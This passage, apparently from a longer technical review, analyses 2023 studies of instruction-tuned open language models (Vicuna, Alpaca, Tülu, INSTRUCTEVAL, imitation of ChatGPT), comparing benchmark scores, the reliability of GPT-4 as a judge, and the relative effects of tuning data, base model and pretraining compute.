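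Neither team counted how many answers contain worked reasoning, and an answer's length is a poor indicator of whether it does. Wang and colleagues also found that answers in a collection of human-written chains of thought average only 53 tokens, fewer than Alpaca's. So Alpaca's answers were long enough to include a few reasoning steps where the instruction called for them.

The best clue to the mix of requests in Vicuna's training data comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which sorts examples from a similar dataset by type. The five largest types were text generation (31%), general questions (16%), coding (16%), brainstorming (8%) and chat (6%). Mathematics is not among them, so it probably makes up no more than 6%. Neither the Alpaca post nor the Vicuna post mentions checking that the answers were correct, and SFT does not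 check them either.

### The claim of "90% ChatGPT quality"

The Vicuna Team announced that the 13-billion-parameter model had more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and of Google's Bard. An asterisk led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The team had used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay, rough estimation, and coding and mathematics. They then put two models' answers to a question into one prompt, and GPT-4 rated both out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. These are the totals out of 800:

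| Compared with | Its total | Vicuna-13B's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, but a ratio of totals makes very different models look close. Untuned LLaMA got 74% of Vicuna's total, so the same arithmetic gives it about 68% of ChatGPT's quality, even though base models often fail to carry out a request at all. Vicuna's total also varied by 66 points depending on which model GPT-4 compared it with, more than the 55 points between it and ChatGPT.

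The post's second result is easier to interpret. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, so it rated ChatGPT's higher on the other 55%.

The reported gains did not include reasoning. The Vicuna Team wrote that their model was not good at tasks involving reasoning or mathematics, and that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers to coding and mathematics questions. The 90% figure spread more widely than these warnings. Gudibande and colleagues describe how such figures led many people in the technology industry to believe that open models were rapidly catching up with commercial ones.

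### Exam scores beside judged quality

Zheng and colleagues turned this method into a test called MT-Bench. It has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores every answer out of 10. They put the scores of LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna next to their MMLU results with five solved examples, all from 2023:

| Model | Tuning tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
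| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, first exchanges only | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, all data | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-13B, all data | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | unknown | 70.0 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | unknown | 86.4 | 8.99 |

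MMLU and MT-Bench measure different things. LLaMA-13B beats LLaMA-7B by 12 points on MMLU but does slightly worse on MT-Bench. Training Vicuna-7B on 3,000 conversations raised its MT-Bench score almost as much as training it on the full dataset, but raised its MMLU score by only 2.1 points instead of 11.9.

Alpaca-7B was trained on nearly as much text as the version of Vicuna that used 3,000 selected conversations. Answers in Vicuna's training data were five times as long on average, and Vicuna scored 1.4 points higher on MT-Bench and 2.8 points lower on MMLU. Answer length may not be the only cause, since Vicuna's conversations were multi-turn, as MT-Bench is, and came from GPT-4 rather than text-davinci-003, the source of Alpaca's answers.

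Training on the full Vicuna data raised MMLU scores by 11.9 points for the 7B model and 5.1 for the 13B model. Vicuna-7B scored about the same as untuned LLaMA-13B. It seems unlikely that ordinary conversations taught the 7B model the answers to so many exam questions. LLaMA-7B had scored only ten points above guessing, and tuning may have made it better at matching what it already knew to one of four options. But the five solved examples in the prompt should already have helped with that, so this explanation is also uncertain.

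An example that Zheng and colleagues chose to show Vicuna's advantage over LLaMA also shows that GPT-4 can miss errors when it grades answers. They asked both 13-billion-parameter models an MMLU question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA listed an increase in the money supply three times. Vicuna wrote three tidy paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment, and GPT-4 called its answer relevant and accurate. But according to the first paragraph, the purchases may push up interest rates on mortgages and car loans, when buying bonds normally raises their price and lowers interest rates.

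GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for a human judge on most questions. Excluding ties, it agreed with expert raters on 85% of first-turn comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. It was also fairly resistant to padding. When Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 answers by adding rephrased copies of their lists, GPT-4 rated the padded version higher in about 9% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 91%.

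In mathematics, however, GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues had it compare LLaMA-13B's and Vicuna-13B's answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgements. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced it to 3. For example, when GPT-4 was given only the question, it correctly found that 19 integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10 (those from −14 to 4). But when it judged an answer of 19 against an answer of 20, it copied the wrong answer's reasoning into its own solution and chose 20.

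The results by category also suggest that Vicuna's resemblance to ChatGPT was weakest in reasoning. These are the shares of comparisons that each model won against the others on MT-Bench:

| Category | LLaMA-13B | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 10.1% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| Writing | 15.1% | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Reasoning | 7.8% | 20.1% | 32.6% |
| Mathematics | 7.5% | 18.0% | 63.8% |

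Vicuna was 6 points behind GPT-3.5 in the humanities and 46 points behind in mathematics. It still beat its base model in every category, but its lead in mathematics could equally have come from clearer answers or more correct ones.

### INSTRUCTEVAL: changes from base to tuned

*INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared tuned models directly with their base models on five tests with fixed answers. The prompts included five solved examples for MMLU, three each for BBH, DROP and CRASS, and none for HumanEval. CRASS is a multiple-choice test about what would have happened if some event had gone differently. The table gives changes in percentage points, except in the last column, which gives the tuned model's average score.

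| Tuned model | MMLU | BBH | DROP | CRASS | HumanEval | Average change | Tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | +3.5 | 0.0 | −2.4 | +2.1 | +1.8 | +1.0 | 39.2 |
| Alpaca-LoRA 30B | +0.6 | +2.0 | −0.3 | +10.6 | +4.9 | +3.6 | 48.6 |
| OPT-IML 30B | +11.3 | +3.0 | +28.0 | +32.5 | +7.9 | +16.5 | 38.7 |
| Flan-T5 11B | +29.3 | +13.6 | +49.7 | +54.7 | 0.0 | +29.5 | 50.8 |

The average gives all five tests equal weight, though their sizes differ greatly. MMLU has 14,042 questions and BBH has 6,511, but Chia and colleagues used only 588 questions for DROP, 275 for CRASS and 164 for HumanEval. Vicuna gained about six questions on CRASS and three on HumanEval. Chance could explain either gain, and perhaps the loss on DROP, but the gain of about 490 questions on MMLU is too large to be chance. The MMLU gain is smaller than the 5.1 points that Zheng and colleagues found, possibly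 because Zheng's team tested the version of Vicuna trained on more data. Vicuna and LLaMA scored the same on BBH.

Alpaca-LoRA applies Alpaca's data to larger LLaMA models using LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Nearly nine-tenths of its average gain comes from the two smallest tests. The gain on CRASS is probably real, because the 7-billion-parameter version improved by a similar 11.7 points. That smaller version's scores on MMLU, BBH and DROP each changed by less than half a point.

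Adding human feedback made little difference. StableVicuna, which is Vicuna trained further with RLHF, averaged 1.7 points higher than Vicuna, mostly because it answered 18 more CRASS questions correctly. On BBH it scored 0.4 points higher.

Chia and colleagues conclude that imitating commercial models does little for problem-solving, and the table supports them. They also conclude that tuning data matters more than pretraining, because OPT-IML and Flan-T5 gained so much from their large collections of existing datasets. This second conclusion is weaker, since each collection was used with a different base model. Subtracting the gains from the tuned scores gives untuned LLaMA 30B an average of 45.0, higher than the 38.7 that OPT-IML 30B reached after tuning.

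### Where the large gains came from

Flan-T5 gained 29.3 points on MMLU, starting from 25.2%, which is no better than guessing. T5's pretraining had not prepared it to answer prompts, so some of the gain must come from learning to use them at all. OPT 30B also started close to guessing, at 27.3%. LLaMA 13B started at 46.2%, so Vicuna had much less of this kind of improvement to make.

A low starting point does not fully explain Flan-T5's gains. After fine-tuning, it scored 54.5% on MMLU and 43.9% on BBH, while untuned LLaMA 13B, which has more parameters, scored 46.2% and 37.1%. *The Flan Collection* (2023) lists both benchmarks as held-out tasks, so Flan-T5's developers had not trained it on them.

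Flan-T5 and OPT-IML almost certainly both trained on DROP. Wei and colleagues' 2021 FLAN datasets include it under reading comprehension. *Orca* (2023), a paper on a later imitation model, lists that 2021 set as one of five parts of the larger collection that Google used for Flan-T5. *Instruction Finetuning for Leaderboard Generation from Empirical AI Research* (2024) takes its DROP instructions from the same collection. For OPT-IML, Iyer and colleagues include a DROP question among their examples of fine-tuning prompts. The prompt gives a report of an American football game and asks how many punts were returned for a score, and the model trains on the answer "1".

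DROP has separate training and test questions, and there is no sign that either team mixed them. But training on thousands of DROP questions teaches a model what they look like and that the answer should be a number or a short phrase. The gains of 49.7 and 28.0 points show how much training on one kind of question can raise scores on that kind, but they are poor evidence that tuning on other tasks improves reasoning.

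CRASS could have a milder version of the same problem. Nothing indicates that either collection included CRASS, but the Flan collection has multiple-choice datasets in a similar format about everyday situations, such as CosmosQA.

Without DROP and CRASS, the gains are smaller but keep roughly the same order. On MMLU and BBH together, Flan-T5 gained an average of 21.5 points, OPT-IML 7.2, Vicuna 1.8 and Alpaca-LoRA 30B 1.3. On BBH alone, OPT-IML gained only one point more than Alpaca-LoRA. Flan-T5 is the only one of the four with a large gain on a reasoning test that was not in its training data, and its base model could barely follow prompts.

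INSTRUCTEVAL also includes Flan-Alpaca, which is Flan-T5 after further tuning on Alpaca's data. Here the two kinds of tuning data act on the same model:

| Test | Flan-T5 11B | Flan-Alpaca 11B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.5 | 50.9 |
| BBH | 43.9 | 23.3 |
| DROP | 67.2 | 62.3 |
| CRASS | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| Relevance of writing, out of 5 | 2.58 | 3.51 |
| Coherence of writing, out of 5 | 3.15 | 3.46 |

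ChatGPT gave the two writing scores. Training on Alpaca's data improved the writing but nearly halved the BBH score, which fell below the 30.3% of untuned T5. Such a steep fall suggests that Flan-Alpaca often gave answers in a form the grader did not accept. However, DROP's scoring also penalises long answers, and the DROP score fell by only 5 points, so some of the BBH loss may be a real loss of ability.

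### The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs

Gudibande and colleagues tested whether more imitation data would bring an open model closer to ChatGPT. Their base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. They combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers, then trained on subsets of this mix ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The requests were varied, with an average BLEU overlap of 8% between each request and the one most similar to it, compared with 61% in a well-known collection of converted datasets.

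They then hired 71 crowd workers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. Three workers judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings favoured ChatGPT slightly more but showed the same trends. Ratings improved with the size of the base model but hardly changed as the amount of imitation data grew.

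The prompts excluded coding because crowd workers could not reliably check it, but the workers often could not check other technical answers either. When asked how a reinforcement learning method called actor-critic improves on an older one, ChatGPT gave a mostly correct answer. The imitation model's answer also had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

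Gudibande and colleagues measured this similarity of style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and LLaMA trained on 150 million tokens of imitation data did so 81% of the time. Two separate ChatGPT answers to the same question agreed on this 83% of the time, so the tuned model had almost no room to match ChatGPT more closely. GPT-4 detected an authoritative tone in 57% of untuned LLaMA's answers, and in 99% after only 20 million tokens of training.

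On benchmarks, however, the models tuned on the broad mix scored no better than their base models and sometimes worse. The benchmarks were MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Using a larger base model improved the scores, but adding more imitation data did not. The researchers conclude that developers of open models should build better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

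Narrow imitation worked much better. For this experiment they took ten questions and answers from Natural Questions and repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of them, asking for similar ones. This produced 6,000 new pairs, with answers of a few words. These are the scores on Natural Questions:

| Model | No tuning | Broad imitation | Narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
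| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on the narrow data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can copy a specific behaviour far more easily than ChatGPT's general abilities. But 6,000 questions can cover only a tiny fraction of the facts that could come up on the test, so most of the improvement probably came from using knowledge LLaMA already had. Gudibande and colleagues similarly say that fine-tuning mainly trains a model to extract what it learned in pretraining.

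The form of the answers could explain much of the table. An answer to Natural Questions is marked right only if it exactly matches a reference. For example, the reference answer to one of the ten starting questions, about when the Los Angeles Dodgers last won the World Series, is "1988". A model tuned on ChatGPT conversations would tend to reply in a full sentence, which would not match, while a model tuned on the narrow data learned to reply with just the year. The effect would be strongest without solved examples in the prompt, but the paper reports three examples in one place and none in another. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between conversational training and the benchmarks caused the losses, but they did not rescore the answers with a more lenient grader.

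Gudibande and colleagues' MMLU result is also hard to reconcile with that of Zheng and colleagues. Both groups tuned LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B largely on ShareGPT conversations and tested them with five examples in the prompt. Gudibande and colleagues found no improvement, while Zheng and colleagues found gains of 11.9 points for the 7B model and 5.1 for the 13B. The difference in training may matter, since Vicuna was trained on 370 million tokens three times and Gudibande and colleagues' models on at most 150 million once, which is more than a sevenfold difference in total tokens. The data mix and training settings also differed.

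The training settings could also matter for the comparison between small and large amounts of data. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the parameters, and Gudibande and colleagues raised it gradually over the first 1,000 steps. At the batch size they give, a run on 20 million tokens would end after about 300 steps. If they used the same schedule for every run, the smaller runs never reached the full learning rate, and the models with more data were also trained at higher learning rates. This difference could have contributed to the falling scores.

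The study's listed limitations include its use of only SFT, with no reinforcement learning, and its fairly simple data collection. Contamination may also have inflated ChatGPT's scores. A more serious limitation for assessing reasoning is that the study did not test on GSM8K, MATH or BBH. Wang and colleagues, who did test on GSM8K and BBH, found that sufficiently varied imitation data could help.

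## Mid-2023: separating the effects of tuning data, model size and pretraining

INSTRUCTEVAL could not separate the effects of the tuning data and the base model. Wang and colleagues separated the two in June 2023 by changing one at a time. They tuned LLaMA-13B separately on 12 datasets. They also combined seven of these datasets into one mixture and used it to tune four sizes of LLaMA and two older models of about 7 billion parameters each. A later version of the paper added two sizes of LLaMA-2. They named the LLaMA models trained on the mixture Tülu, after a hybrid camel.

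To save time, they scored GSM8K on 200 random questions from the 1,319 in the test set, so each question is worth half a percentage point. The grader took the last number in the output as the answer, which can lower base models' scores but seems to have had little effect here. Untuned LLaMA scored 10.0%, 14.5%, 36.0% and 50.0%, from the smallest model to the largest, compared with the 11.0%, 17.8%, 35.6% and 50.9% that Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported on the full test in *LLaMA*.

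### Twelve datasets on one base model

These are some of the results for LLaMA-13B. BBH appears twice because Wang and colleagues ran it once with examples that included reasoning and once with examples that gave only answers. GPT-4 preference is the share of 805 requests for which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to text-davinci-003's.

| Tuning data | GSM8K | BBH, written steps | BBH, answers only | GPT-4 preference |
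|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 39.3 | 37.1 | – |
| SuperNI (converted datasets) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Alpaca | 9.5 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 16.5 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 27.0 | 40.4 | 23.1 | 70.5 |
| Chain of thought | 40.0 | 41.9 | 38.7 | 6.0 |
| Human-written mixture | 38.5 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 35.0 |
| Full mixture (Tülu) | 40.5 | 43.3 | 40.7 | 56.5 |

Alpaca's data appears to have made LLaMA worse at arithmetic problems, but the evidence is thin. The base model solved 29 of the 200 questions and the Alpaca-tuned model 19. If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the 5-point difference would be 3.2 points, so the loss would be about 1.5 standard errors. But both models probably answered the same questions, and then what matters is how many they disagreed on. If $b$ is the number that only the base model solved and $c$ the number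 that only the tuned model solved, the loss in standard errors is about

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Here $b-c$ is 10. If the tuned model solved nothing that the base model missed, $z$ is 10/√10, or 3.2. If the two models solved none of the same questions, it is 10/√48, or 1.4. The true value is between these, but the published scores don't show where. The 7-billion-parameter model also fell from 10.0% to 7.5% after training on Alpaca's data, so a small real loss is more likely than not.

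The 12.5-point gain from ShareGPT data is about three standard errors, even on the less favourable assumption that the scores come from separate samples. This is the best evidence that Vicuna's recipe could improve a reasoning score, and it limits Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion that imitation data mainly transfers style. However, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell slightly with the same data, from 10.0% to 9.5%.

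The source of the answers matters too. The GPT4-Alpaca dataset has the same instructions as Alpaca, but GPT-4 wrote the answers, which are two and a half times as long. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 7 points higher on GSM8K than the one trained on Alpaca's answers. The gap is about two standard errors, and the experiment does not show whether the better teacher model or the longer answers caused it.

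Wang and colleagues suggest that many datasets lower GSM8K scores because they contain few written chains of reasoning, so the model partly forgets how to produce them. The BBH scores partly support this. After training on SuperNI, whose answers average 39 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.4% on BBH when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, and 3.3% when they included reasoning. The model could still do many of the tasks, but it had lost the ability to work through them in writing, or at least to finish with an answer the grader could find. Training on ShareGPT had the opposite effect on the 13-billion-parameter model. Its BBH score rose by a point with written reasoning and fell by 14 points without it, as one would expect after training on long answers.

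The largest gain on GSM8K is less impressive than it looks because the chain-of-thought data used in tuning includes GSM8K's own training problems. This data comes from the reasoning datasets that Chung and colleagues collected for Flan-PaLM. It contains no similar training problems for BBH, where it raised the score by only 2.6 points.

Tülu's training mixture also includes this data, which explains why the imitation data in the mixture seems to add so little. Wang and colleagues also trained LLaMA on only the human-written part of the mixture, which includes the chain-of-thought data but not ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca or a set of coding exercises written by text-davinci-003. Adding those three changed the GSM8K score by −0.5, +2.0, +1.0 and −1.0 points at the four model sizes, all well within sampling error. ShareGPT's effect on GSM8K scores is visible only when the model has not already trained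 on GSM8K problems.

The gains also depend on the models writing out their reasoning. When the examples in the prompt gave only final answers, the untuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 7.0% on GSM8K and Tülu scored 4.5%. At 65 billion parameters, the scores were 14.0% and 10.0%. So the tuned models were better at producing or using helpful steps, but no better at reaching the answer without them.

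GPT-4's preferences were a poor guide to benchmark performance. The model trained on chains of thought was among the best on GSM8K but won only 6% of the comparisons GPT-4 judged. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers.

### Four base models with the same tuning

Wang and colleagues compared base models of nearly equal size, using the full mixture. Pythia is a family of research models from the non-profit group EleutherAI. The token counts below come from Wang and colleagues.

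| Base model | Pretraining tokens | GSM8K, untuned | GSM8K, tuned | Gain | BBH, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 3.0 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 27.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 3.5 | 16.0 | 12.5 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 10.0 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 38.5 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 12.0 | 37.0 | 25.0 | 44.2 |

The better base model stays better after tuning, and on GSM8K its lead grows. The two LLaMA models are 2 points apart before tuning and 12 points apart after it, which makes it impossible to say how much each factor contributed. Going from untuned LLaMA-7B to tuned LLaMA-2-7B raises the score by 27 points. If the better pretraining comes first, it adds 2 points and the tuning adds 25. If the tuning comes first, it adds 15 points and the better pretraining adds 12. Both accounts are correct. The 10 points that move from one factor to the other are the interaction:

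$$(37.0 - 12.0) - (25.0 - 10.0) = 10.0$$

These 10 points appear only when the model has both the newer pretraining and the tuning. Splitting them equally would bring the total credited to pretraining to 7 points and to tuning to 20, but the equal split would be a bookkeeping convention rather than a finding.

The interaction is also the least certain number, because it combines the sampling errors of four scores. If those errors are independent, its standard error is 5.6 points, so the 10-point estimate is less than two standard errors from zero. At 13 billion parameters the interaction is only 2 points, since tuning raised LLaMA by 26 points, from 14.5% to 40.5%, and LLaMA-2 by 28, from 25.0% to 53.0%. One plausible explanation is that GSM8K scores barely reflect differences between weak models. If both untuned 7-billion-parameter models fail most problems because they lack some basic skill,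 such as keeping a chain of steps on track, anything else LLaMA-2 learned from its extra text can't affect its score until tuning supplies that skill. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 would already have had enough of the skill to show its advantage without tuning.

How much a model benefits also depends on how the gain is measured. In percentage points, LLaMA-2 gained more than twice as much as OPT. But the odds of a correct answer, $p/(1-p)$, rose about fivefold for OPT and Pythia, 4.3-fold for LLaMA-2 and threefold for LLaMA. The weakest base models therefore gained most in odds, although OPT's ratio is unreliable because it started with only six correct answers.

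### LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion parameters

| LLaMA size | GSM8K, untuned | GSM8K, ShareGPT | GSM8K, Tülu | Tülu's gain | BBH, untuned | BBH, Tülu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 33.0 | 38.5 |
| 13B | 14.5 | 27.0 | 40.5 | 26.0 | 39.3 | 43.3 |
| 30B | 36.0 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 17.0 | 49.5 | 51.9 |
| 65B | 50.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 9.0 | 58.1 | 54.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit most from instruction tuning. The BBH results fit this conclusion, with the gain shrinking at each increase in model size and becoming a loss at 65 billion parameters, but on GSM8K the gain is largest at 13 billion.

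On GSM8K, tuning raised scores about as much as moving to the next model size. Tülu 13B scored slightly higher than untuned LLaMA-30B, and Tülu 30B slightly higher than untuned LLaMA-65B. On BBH, this was true only for the smallest model. Tülu 7B came within a point of untuned LLaMA-13B, but Tülu 13B was 6 points behind untuned LLaMA-30B. Since the tuning data included GSM8K problems but no BBH tasks, BBH is the fairer measure of how tuning affected general reasoning, and on BBH a larger base model was usually the better choice.

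The untuned 65-billion-parameter model could also do more than its score of 50% suggests. Touvron and colleagues had untuned LLaMA generate 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem and took the most common answer. This vote scored 18.1% at 7 billion parameters, 29.3% at 13 billion, 53.1% at 30 billion and 69.7% at 65 billion. Tülu, giving a single answer, scored higher than the vote at the two smaller sizes, about the same at 30 billion, and more than 10 points lower at 65 billion. On many problems that the largest untuned model could get wrong in a single attempt, its most frequent answer was already correct, which left less for tuning to add.

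The models in the table differ in the amount of training data as well as size. Meta trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. The steps from 7 to 13 billion parameters and from 30 to 65 billion therefore isolate the effect of size, and untuned GSM8K scores rose by 4.5 and 14 points. The largest rise, 21.5 points from 13 to 30 billion, came with both a larger model and 40% more training text.

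### How much computation each model took

Parameters and tokens together determine most of the cost of pretraining. The usual estimate of the number of arithmetic operations is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) credits the rule to Kaplan and colleagues, and applies it to OPT with 180 billion tokens.

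But 180 billion tokens is the size of OPT's corpus, and the model probably read parts of it more than once. Zhang and colleagues' OPT paper describes a learning rate that falls over 300 billion tokens. The hardware records also fit 300 billion tokens better than 180 billion. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) takes a training time of 793.5 hours from Meta's logbook. With 992 processors each running at up to 147 trillion operations per second, that comes to 4.2 × 10²³ operations, close to the total of 4.3 × 10²³ that the web page *OPT 175B* takes from Meta's training notes. The rule gives 3.2 × 10²³ for 300 billion tokens and only 1.9 × 10²³ for 180 billion.

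Recomputation probably explains the remaining difference. To save memory, developers often discard the results of the prediction pass and compute them again later, which raises the 6 in the rule to about 8. With 8 operations and 300 billion tokens, the total is 4.2 × 10²³. Iyer and colleagues also put 2 billion tuning tokens at 0.6% of OPT's pretraining, which implies about 330 billion pretraining tokens. So 300 billion is the better figure, and OPT went through its corpus about 1.7 times.

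| Model | Tokens read | 6 × parameters × tokens | A100 processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | about 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 809,472 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 135,168 |
| LLaMA-65B | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1,022,362 |

The processor-hours are from Touvron and colleagues, who estimated OPT's from its logs. LLaMA-13B took about a quarter of OPT-175B's computation and a sixth of its processor time, but scored 46.9% on MMLU with five examples, against 34.2% for OPT. More computation therefore can't explain LLaMA-13B's advantage. It may explain a little of LLaMA-65B's advantage, since that model took 1.7 times as much computation as OPT.

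A better division between parameters and tokens is part of the answer. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla model, estimates the number of tokens that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. For a model of 175 billion parameters, two of its methods give 4.3 and 12 trillion tokens, at least 14 times what OPT was trained on. Interpolating in the table for the lower estimate suggests that the best use of OPT's computation would have been to train a model of about 46 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. These estimates concern how well a model predicts text and do not translate directly into GSM8K scores.

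Later developers went much further in the same direction. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, and gets 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is three times the figure for LLaMA-65B, although Qwen3-8B has only an eighth of the parameters, so a model's size has become a poor guide to how much training it has had.

### What the token count leaves out

Wang and colleagues think LLaMA probably did better than OPT and Pythia because it was trained on more text, though they say better text may also have helped. Their comparison can't separate the two effects. About 4.5% of LLaMA's training text was code from GitHub, 2.5% was scientific papers and 2% was from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For the smaller LLaMA models, these sources total 90 billion tokens, half the size of OPT's entire corpus. OPT's corpus had no sections of code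 or scientific papers. Its Reddit threads also contain questions and answers, but Stack Exchange's users vote on answers, and Meta sorted the answers to each question from the highest score to the lowest.

LLaMA's developers also filtered web pages with a classifier that favoured the kind of page Wikipedia cites. LLaMA's tokeniser splits every number into single digits, whereas OPT's can keep a multi-digit number as one token. Splitting numbers this way may help with arithmetic, and it means that a token isn't quite the same unit for the two models. The architectures also differ. LLaMA-2 was trained on twice as many tokens as LLaMA, but Meta also changed the mix of data and cleaned it more thoroughly, so even that comparison does not isolate the effect of data quantity.

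Comparing Pythia with OPT gives a rough check on the role of code. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, including the code and scientific papers that OPT lacked. If OPT 6.7B was trained on about 300 billion tokens, as its learning-rate schedule suggests, Pythia was trained on roughly the same amount of text. After the same tuning, Pythia scored 2.5 points higher on GSM8K and 1.3 higher on BBH. The standard error on GSM8K is 3.5 points, so the difference there could be noise. Some code and science in the corpus evidently wasn't enough to produce LLaMA's results at this scale.

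A cleaner test is to keep the base model and add text. Google made its Minerva models by training PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens from scientific papers and web pages with mathematics, which is about 5% of the amount in PaLM's pretraining. These are the scores that Touvron and colleagues list:

| Size | GSM8K, PaLM | GSM8K, Minerva | MATH, PaLM | MATH, Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4.1 | 16.2 | 1.5 | 14.1 |
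| 62B | 33.0 | 52.4 | 4.4 | 27.6 |
| 540B | 56.5 | 68.5 | 8.8 | 33.6 |

The gains on GSM8K, between 12 and 19 points, are about as large as those from Tülu's instruction tuning, and the gains on MATH are larger relative to the models' starting scores. A small amount of well-chosen text can therefore produce gains that hundreds of billions of ordinary tokens may not, and comparing base models by token count alone would not show this effect.

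Touvron and colleagues write that LLaMA-65B outperforms Minerva 62B on GSM8K despite having no fine-tuning on mathematics, but their table shows this only when answers are chosen by majority vote over many samples (69.7% to 68.5%). With single answers, LLaMA-65B scores slightly lower than Minerva 62B (50.9% to 52.4%). It scores far lower on MATH (10.6% to 27.6%).

### Which matters more, the tuning data or the base model?

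INSTRUCTEVAL concluded that tuning data matters most. Gudibande and colleagues advised developers to build better base models, and Wang and colleagues call the base model "extremely important", while also finding that the right data can be extremely effective for a particular skill. Their own results show why the general question has no single answer. These are the lowest and highest scores when one factor varies and the others stay fixed:

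| What varies | What stays fixed | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning data | LLaMA-13B | 4.0–40.5 | 4.5–43.3 | 30.4–50.6 |
| Base model | full mixture, about 7B | 13.5–37.0 | 27.9–44.2 | 32.6–49.2 |
| Size | full mixture, LLaMA | 25.0–59.0 | 38.5–54.4 | 44.8–59.2 |

By this measure, tuning data matters more than the base model on all three tests, although the paper is often cited for the importance of the base model. But the width of each range depends on which options the researchers included. Without SuperNI, the range for tuning data on BBH shrinks to between 28.4% and 43.3%, slightly narrower than the range for base models. On GSM8K, the choice between Alpaca and ShareGPT makes a 17.5-point difference, and the choice between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B makes a 12-point difference. Gudibande and colleagues had tested a narrow range of tuning data, mainly varying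 the amount of one broad kind of imitation data, so it isn't surprising that the base model seemed to matter more in their study.

The choice of base models has a similar effect. INSTRUCTEVAL found its largest gains with T5 and OPT, which started near the level of guessing on MMLU. A low starting score can be misleading, as Wang and colleagues' results for Pythia on BBH show. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, untuned Pythia scored 0.0% and the tuned model 31.7%. When the examples wrote out their reasoning, the scores were 28.1% and 29.2%. The same tuning therefore appears to add either about 32 points or about one, depending on the prompt. Guessing would score well above zero, so untuned Pythia must have been writing something that the grader could not match.

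As with OPT-IML, adding examples to the prompt often reduced the gain from tuning. On MMLU, Tülu 65B scored 0.5 points above its base model with no examples and 2.5 points below it with five. At 30 billion parameters, the gain fell from 3.1 points to 0.5. At 7 billion, it was 13.3 points in both settings, so familiarity with the question format can't explain all of the smallest model's gain.

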